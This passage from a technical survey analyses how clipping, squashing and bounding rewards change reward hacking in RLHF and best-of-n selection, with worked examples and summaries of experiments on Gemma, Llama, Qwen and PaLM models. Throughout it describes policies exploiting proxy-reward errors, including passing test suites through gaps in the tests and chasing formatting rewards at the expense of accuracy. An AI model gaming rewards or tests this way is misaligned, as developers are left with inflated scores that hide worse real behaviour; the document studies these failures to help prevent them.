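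$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a difference in means of 1 and $\sigma_c = 1$, this happens at about $n = 7$ if $\sigma_w = 1.5$, and at about $n = 3{,}000$ if $\sigma_w = 1.25$. Yet the reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one 71 percent of the time in the first case and 73 percent in the second, so pairwise accuracy is very weak evidence about the upper tail. Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores are consistent with their analysis. Hsu and colleagues saw similar reversals on mathematics and multiple-choice problems, where best-of-$n$ accuracy typically fell at large $n$ while the proxy score kept rising.

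*Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise finds that a proxy that misranks the best responses can look acceptable at a small divergence and fail at a larger one. If a proxy ranks the worse half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the better half, a policy that returns only the better half is 0.69 nats from the reference and beats it in 75 percent of comparisons. A policy that returns only the responses the proxy scores highest gives answers of median quality and wins about 50 percent of comparisons.

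Measuring this part of the distribution requires true outcomes for high-scoring responses. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit that compares each response's proxy-score rank with its true utility in the upper tail. Because the audit uses ranks, rescaling the scores with an increasing function doesn't change its result. It can therefore show where selection starts to do harm, but estimating $\sigma$ also requires the size of each error. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses per prompt with both rewards, which would allow such an estimate down to probabilities of about 1 in 8,000. However, any mistakes that the proxy shares with the 70-billion-parameter model would cancel out of the measured error, and a proxy trained on that model's labels is likely to share many of them.

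## What clipping or squashing the reward does and does not guarantee

No sample can rule out extreme scores, so developers often limit the range of the reward directly. Clipping replaces every score beyond a fixed threshold with the threshold. Squashing passes the score through a smooth, bounded, increasing function such as the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-r})$. Either step gives the proxy reward a range of finite width $M_r$, which makes it sub-Gaussian with parameter $M_r/2$ under any reference policy. But the limit on exploited error requires a bound on the error $r - r^*$, and a bounded proxy provides one only if the true reward is also bounded.

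### A bounded proxy and an unbounded loss

The earlier proxy scores responses between 0 and 1 and is right except on a few harmful responses, whose true reward is $-1{,}000$. Suppose the proxy gives these responses a reward of 1, their total probability under the reference policy is one in a million, and all other responses average 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that gives a harmful response half the time has a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats from the reference policy. It raises the average proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the average true reward by about 500. No policy can change the average proxy reward by more than 1, so the size of the loss can't be inferred from the proxy score.

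This is consistent with the theorem. The errors run from 0 to 1,001, so the smallest valid $\sigma$ is 190 and the margin is 671. A developer who took $\sigma = 1/2$ from the proxy's range would compute a margin of 1.76, when the actual exploited error is about 280 times that.

Clipping the true reward as well makes the small margin valid, but only for the clipped true reward. Let $r^*_F$ be the true reward with a floor at $-F$, and let $s = r^*_F - r^*$ be the loss below the floor. Then

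$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} r^* - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} r^* = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi} r^*_F - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} r^*_F\right) - \left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi} s - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} s\right).$$

The square-root limit with a small $\sigma$ covers only the first bracket. In the example, with a floor at 0, the floored reward falls by 0.25, and the other 500 points of loss are in the second bracket.

Clipping loses nothing on some tasks because the true reward is already bounded, as when an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. But trading returns are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account, so clipping can itself misspecify the reward. Suppose one strategy always earns \$100, and another earns \$500 in 99 percent of cases and loses \$100,000 in the rest. The second loses \$505 on average.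 If the developer clips each outcome at plus or minus \$1,000, the second strategy's average becomes a gain of \$485, and the agent prefers it to the safe strategy. The original proxy measured profit exactly, so clipping created all of the error.

In Atari video games, as Kwa and colleagues mention, the reward is conventionally the change in score, clipped to lie between $-1$ and 1. This puts games with very different scoring on one scale, but a bonus of 100 points then counts no more than a single point. Because each change in score is clipped separately, the total reward over 5,000 steps can still range from $-5{,}000$ to 5,000, and the square-root-of-KL limit for a whole game would have to use that range.

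### Best-of-n makes the same choices after squashing

Squashing the reward with a strictly increasing function keeps the order of the scores, so best-of-$n$ returns the same response from the same $n$ draws. The policy, its KL divergence and its true gain therefore stay the same, and only the measured error changes.

A smaller measured error after squashing is not evidence of better behaviour. In the letter example, best-of-4 returns the polished summary with the false claim 41 percent of the time, at a divergence of 0.58 nats. The true gain and the exploited error are both 0.58. Squashing both rewards with the function $r/(1+r)$ turns the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75. The exploited error then drops to 0.07, and its share of the proxy gain falls from 50 to 23 percent, but best-of-4 still returns the polished summary 41 percent of the time. If the developer squashes only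 the proxy and leaves the true reward in its old units, the measured exploited error becomes negative, at $-0.27$.

The invariance has two exceptions. First, rounding can make very high scores tie, because the sigmoid equals exactly 1 for scores above about 17 in single-precision arithmetic and above about 6 in bfloat16, a format common in training. Second, when the score is a sum of several rewards, squashing each one before adding them can change the order. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response has a 90 percent chance of beating a reference response on each property. Another has a 45 percent chance on the first and a 99 percent chance on the second. Their raw scores, which are log-odds, have the same sum. After a log-sigmoid transformation,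 which turns each score into the logarithm of its probability, the first response has the higher sum because the product of its probabilities is higher ($0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, compared with $0.45 \times 0.99 \approx 0.45$).

Hard clipping gives every response at or above the ceiling the same score. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the reference policy's responses to each prompt reach the ceiling, and best-of-$n$ breaks ties at random. As $n$ grows, the policy approaches the reference policy restricted to those responses. For any $n$, no response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference policy. With a ceiling at the 99th percentile, a mis-scored response with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy reaches a probability of at most one in 10,000. Without the ceiling, if that response had the highest score, best-of-$n$ would almost always return it for large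 enough $n$.

Clipping provides this protection, but it ignores all differences above the ceiling. In the letter example, unclipped best-of-$n$ ends up with an average true reward of 1.0 because it always returns the polished summary. With a ceiling at 2, the accurate and polished summaries tie, and the average rises to 1.5. With a ceiling at 1, the vague summary joins the tie, and the average drops to 1.25.

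### The density-ratio cap in KL-penalized training

Squashing does change the outcome of KL-penalized training, because the exact solution depends on the size of the reward differences. That solution is

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\mid x\big].$$

For each prompt, let the proxy reward lie between $a$ and $a + M_r$. The numerator is at most $\exp((a+M_r)/\beta)$. The denominator is an average of terms that are each at least $\exp(a/\beta)$. Dividing one by the other gives

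$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \le \exp\!\left(\frac{M_r}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and averaging gives the earlier bound of $M_r/\beta$ on the KL divergence. For strong penalties, the variance bound from the proof of Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter one. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and $\psi$ as the log moment-generating function of the proxy reward, the divergence is $\lambda\psi'(\lambda) - \psi(\lambda)$. Its derivative is $\lambda\psi''(\lambda)$, which is at most $\lambda M_r^2/4$, so the divergence is at most $M_r^2/(8\beta^2)$. The table uses the smaller of the two bounds on the divergence, with $M_r = 1$.

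| $\beta$ | Largest probability ratio | Largest KL (nats) | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.125 | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 3.1 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 20 | no useful limit |
| 0.005 | $7\times10^{86}$ | 200 | no useful limit |

The cap holds for any true reward, including one with a heavy lower tail. For a nonnegative loss $s$ of any kind,

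$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\, s \;\le\; \exp\!\left(\frac{M_r}{\beta}\right)\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\, s.$$

In the example with a loss of 1,000, the average loss is 0.001 under the reference policy and at most 0.15 at $\beta = 0.2$. At $\beta = 0.05$, it depends on the proxy rewards of the other responses. If those are all 0, the optimized policy gives a harmful response 99.8 percent of the time. If they are all 0.5, harmful responses become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others, so the policy gives one 2.2 percent of the time, for an average loss of about 22.

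To use this bound, a developer has to know the average loss under the reference policy, but an ordinary sample from that policy would probably contain none of the harmful responses.

The cap depends only on the ratio $M_r/\beta$, so squashing the reward to a tenth of its range and dividing $\beta$ by ten leaves the cap unchanged. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a divergence bound proportional to $B/\beta$ for rewards between 0 and $B$, and treats $B$ as the setting that controls how far the policy can move. In one example, a base model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one, the neutral answer rises only to 23 percent. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69 percent. Both rewards are bounded, but the second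 has three times the range, which raises the cap from 2.7 to 20.

The cap also applies to the exact solution to the penalized objective, which training may not reach. The cap requires a fixed penalty on the divergence of the whole response from the original reference policy. If the training code lowers $\beta$ to hold the divergence near a target, the cap rises. Without a penalty there is no cap, and the highest expected reward comes from always returning the highest-scoring response, even if it scores only a thousandth higher than the next.

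Even with moderate penalties, optimizing a bounded proxy can produce the usual rise and fall in true reward. In Wahi's example with five outputs and both rewards between 0 and 1, the average true reward under proxy A starts at 0.31, peaks near 0.67 as the penalty weakens, and falls to 0.40 at $\beta = 0.05$.

### Where the errors lie along the score

Squashing helps at a given divergence if the proxy's errors are concentrated among its highest scores, because it shrinks the reward differences there relative to those among lower scores. In the letter example, optimizing the raw proxy with a penalty of $\beta = 1.44$ gives a true gain of 0.375 at a divergence of 0.33 nats. Squashing the proxy by $r/(1+r)$ and using $\beta = 0.34$ gives the same divergence, but lowers the polished summary's probability from 40 to 31 percent and raises the true gain to 0.48.

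Squashing can hurt if the errors are at lower proxy scores. Suppose the vague summary is the overrated one, with a true reward of $-1$, and the polished summary is entirely correct, with a true reward of 3. The proxy scores, and therefore the two policies, are the same as before. The raw proxy then gives a true gain of 1.03, and the squashed proxy gives 0.75.

Measurements support the first case for at least one reward model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) converted their reward model's scores into the probability that it prefers a policy's response to one from the starting model. This probability at first tracked how often an independent judge preferred the policy's responses, but the relationship weakened above roughly 0.8.

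### Squashing the average instead of each response

Kwa and colleagues warn against applying the bounded function to the average reward. A developer who only needs the average reward to be high enough might maximize its sigmoid, minus a KL penalty. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise the average arbitrarily far with almost no divergence from the reference policy, so the sigmoid approaches its maximum while the penalty approaches zero. Every nearly optimal policy therefore stays close to the reference policy, and a light-tailed true reward hardly improves.

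With the earlier power-law error, one policy raised the average error by 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.020 nats, by giving responses with errors above 10,000 one time in a thousand. Suppose the reward is centred so that its average under the reference policy is zero, and $\beta = 0.1$. The sigmoid of 15 is almost exactly 1, so this policy achieves an objective of 0.998. A policy that raises the true reward by 3 with a KL divergence of 4.5 nats achieves only $0.953 - 0.45 = 0.503$, so the developer's objective strongly favours the exploit.

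Squashing each response's reward before averaging removes this incentive. The extreme responses occur one time in a thousand and can each add at most 1, so they raise the average by at most 0.001. That is less than the penalty of 0.002, so the exploiting policy does worse overall than the reference policy. In a toy model, Kwa and colleagues separate the frequency of exploitation from its severity, the size of the error each time. If training caps the divergence but not the reward, a policy can keep raising its score by making the exploits more severe, and bounding each response's reward prevents this.

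Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward function prevents their worst case, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward doesn't improve. Bounding the proxy changes what the optimizer has an incentive to do, but not which policies exist near the reference policy. If the true reward has a heavy lower tail, some of those policies still have an arbitrarily low average true reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

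### Experiments with squashed rewards

Fu and colleagues compared several ways of shaping the reward on Gemma2-2B, a small open language model. They trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Their own method, Preference As Reward, scores several responses from the starting model to the same prompt, subtracts each score from the score of the policy's response, applies a sigmoid to each difference and averages the results. The next table shows results after one pass through about 33,000 training examples. The win rate is against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length and judged by DeepSeek-V3. MT-Bench scores the quality of two-turn conversations.

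| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred reward | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of centred reward | 70.8 | 5.06 |

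Training on the unshaped reward ruined the model. In one case, the policy answered a request for a presentation on aerospace electronics with a string of meaningless technical terms. Clipping did no better, although it bounds the reward at every step, probably because the limits in this version follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores. In separate runs with a fixed ceiling, lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

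Centring the reward before applying the sigmoid matters as much as bounding it. Without centring, responses that score 6 and 8 get sigmoid values of 0.9975 and 0.9997, and the policy learns almost nothing from the difference. Subtracting a reference score of 6 first changes these values to 0.50 and 0.88. Fu and colleagues found that a single reference response worked about as well as ten, and that an uncentred sigmoid performed substantially worse.

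The density-ratio cap can't explain these results. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the cap is $e^{200}$. They attribute the results to training stability, because very large rewards make the critic's predictions inaccurate, which leads to overly large policy updates. Their runs with sigmoid rewards had a smaller and steadier critic error. They also prove that if the reward at each step lies between $-1$ and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. But with their value of $\gamma = 0.999$ this bound is one million, so the measured critic error is better evidence for their explanation than the theorem.

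A second set of experiments covered four base models and several training methods on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With PPO, the unshaped reward eventually drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero and made Llama3.1-8B collapse too, while the sigmoid reward kept both models stable. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either reward. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, as the stability explanation predicts, because GRPO has no critic. GRPO also divides the rewards in each group of responses by their standard deviation, which cancels much of the sigmoid's change in scale. In a group of five, no response can be more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, with or without squashing.

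In one of the GRPO runs, the policy exploited a bounded reward. On Llama3.1-8B, the proxy reward kept rising between about 1,700 and 4,200 steps while the win rate fell, with and without the sigmoid. The win rate dropped from 0.68 to 0.52 in the unshaped run and ended near 0.62 in the sigmoid run. A model trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, reached about 0.74. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped run finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81 for the sigmoid run. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method hardly improves the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the win rate stays high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates.

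Several policies in these experiments improved greatly at divergences too large for the square-root limit to guarantee any improvement. If the true reward is the judge's probability of preferring the policy's response, then it and the squashed proxy both lie between 0 and 1, so the limit applies with $\sigma = 1$. Both rewards average 0.5 at the start, because the policy is then identical to the starting model, so the proxy can gain at most 0.5. The limit guarantees an improvement in true reward only when the proxy gain exceeds $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is possible only below 0.125 nats.

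Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid reward, $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma$ here denotes the sigmoid. The reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ marks a response that is good enough, by default the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on that prompt. The transformed reward is at most 0 but has no lower bound, because it keeps falling linearly as responses get worse. Making a good response look slightly better raises it very little. With a penalty coefficient of 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies its relative probability by about 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed reward.

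An upper bound on the reward is enough to cap the density ratio if some responses are known to score well. Since 15 percent of the starting model's responses beat the reference score, the normalizing average $Z$ is at least $0.15 \times 2^{-1/\beta}$, and the optimal policy makes no response more than $6.7 \times 2^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the starting model does. This cap is 213 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 7 million at $\beta = 0.05$.

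They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO for 20,000 steps at many penalty strengths. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. At similar divergences, policies trained on the transformed reward had fewer very high and very low scores. They also relied less on two tricks that the reward models scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Neither centring nor the log-sigmoid alone improved on the raw reward. For centring, this follows from theory, because an offset for each prompt doesn't change the optimum.

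The transformed reward needed a smaller penalty coefficient to reach the same divergence, so the improvement at equal divergence isn't just the effect of a stronger penalty. The improvement supports the idea that these reward models' high scores were less reliable than their low ones. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, which used a single fixed coefficient of 0.005, the log-sigmoid reward prevented the collapse, but the trained model's win rate remained below that of the starting model.

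Wang, Lin and colleagues tested bounded rewards without training the language model, using a reward model to adjust the probability of each token as the language model writes a response. They prove that if the user's utility is known, the best reward between 0 and $B$ gives $B$ to responses whose utility is above a threshold for that prompt and 0 to those below. The best threshold equals the resulting policy's average utility. In practice, they smooth the step into a sigmoid and estimate the threshold from ten sampled responses.

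An experiment with Qwen3-8B on questions from Reddit compared this with capping the reward at $B$. It used two decoding methods, reward-guided search and controlled decoding. Controlled decoding relies on a trained predictor of the final reward.

| Reward | Reward-guided search | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without a reward | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Unshaped | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped at $B$ | 3.29 | 2.96 |
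| Sigmoid around the estimated threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

Capping helped slightly with one method and removed nearly all of the gain with the other. The scores in the table come from the same reward model that guided the decoding, so they can't show whether the responses improved. To test this, Wang, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare responses. Averaged over their settings, their method won or tied 67 percent of comparisons with the unshaped reward. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes ties, so the unshaped reward could also have won or tied more than half of the comparisons.

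### Pass/fail rewards

An automatic check that returns 1 or 0 is a bounded proxy without any clipping. If the true reward is also 1 or 0, the square-root limit holds. But the earlier condition on $\sigma_e/\sigma_r$ shows that the ranges alone are never enough to guarantee an improvement.

The penalized optimum has a stronger property here. Suppose the reference policy passes the check on a given prompt with probability $a$. Each accepted response then becomes

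$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1 - a + a\,e^{1/\beta}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{a}$$

times likelier, however weak the penalty. Because the factor is the same for all accepted responses, the share of them that are wrong doesn't change. If half of the reference policy's programs pass a test suite and 1 in 100 of those is wrong, at most 1 percent of the optimized policy's programs are wrong but accepted.

Hard prompts are more dangerous. Suppose the reference policy passes the tests only once in 1,000 attempts, and nine out of ten passes exploit a gap in the tests. Those false passes make up 0.09 percent of responses before training, and their share approaches 90 percent as the KL penalty weakens. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that passes only by exploiting gaps, so the outcome depends on which passing responses the optimizer finds first.

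Pass/fail rewards for mathematical reasoning can have such a gap. Fu and colleagues cite *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that a reward based only on the final answer can reinforce invalid reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. The check is right about the answer, but the developer also wants sound reasoning. Yuan and colleagues address this with a rubric that assesses the intermediate steps.

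Developers often add further rule-based rewards to the check, for instance for correct formatting. Even when bounded, these rewards can draw the policy away from the task. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this for Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Without regularization, the model focused too much on the formatting reward, at the expense of accuracy on test problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar run that summed rewards for correct answers and desirable behaviour. By step 1302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy was falling.

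*What Broke & Why* argues that changing the weights in such a sum only moves the problem elsewhere, and instead gives the behavioural rewards only when the answer is correct. In a simplified version, let $c$ be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, and let the behavioural reward $b$ lie between 0 and 1. The sum $c + b$ gives a rejected answer with $b = 1$ the same score as an accepted answer with $b = 0$, whereas the gated reward $c(1+b)$ gives every rejected answer 0 and every accepted answer at least 1.

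The gated reward also gives a guarantee that requires no KL divergence or assumption about tails. Since $c(1+b)$ is at most $2c$, the share of accepted answers is at least half the average reward. An average gated reward of 1.2 implies that the check accepts at least 60 percent of answers, while the same average for the sum implies only 20 percent. However, the guarantee covers only acceptance, and a wrong answer that passes the check also receives the behavioural reward.
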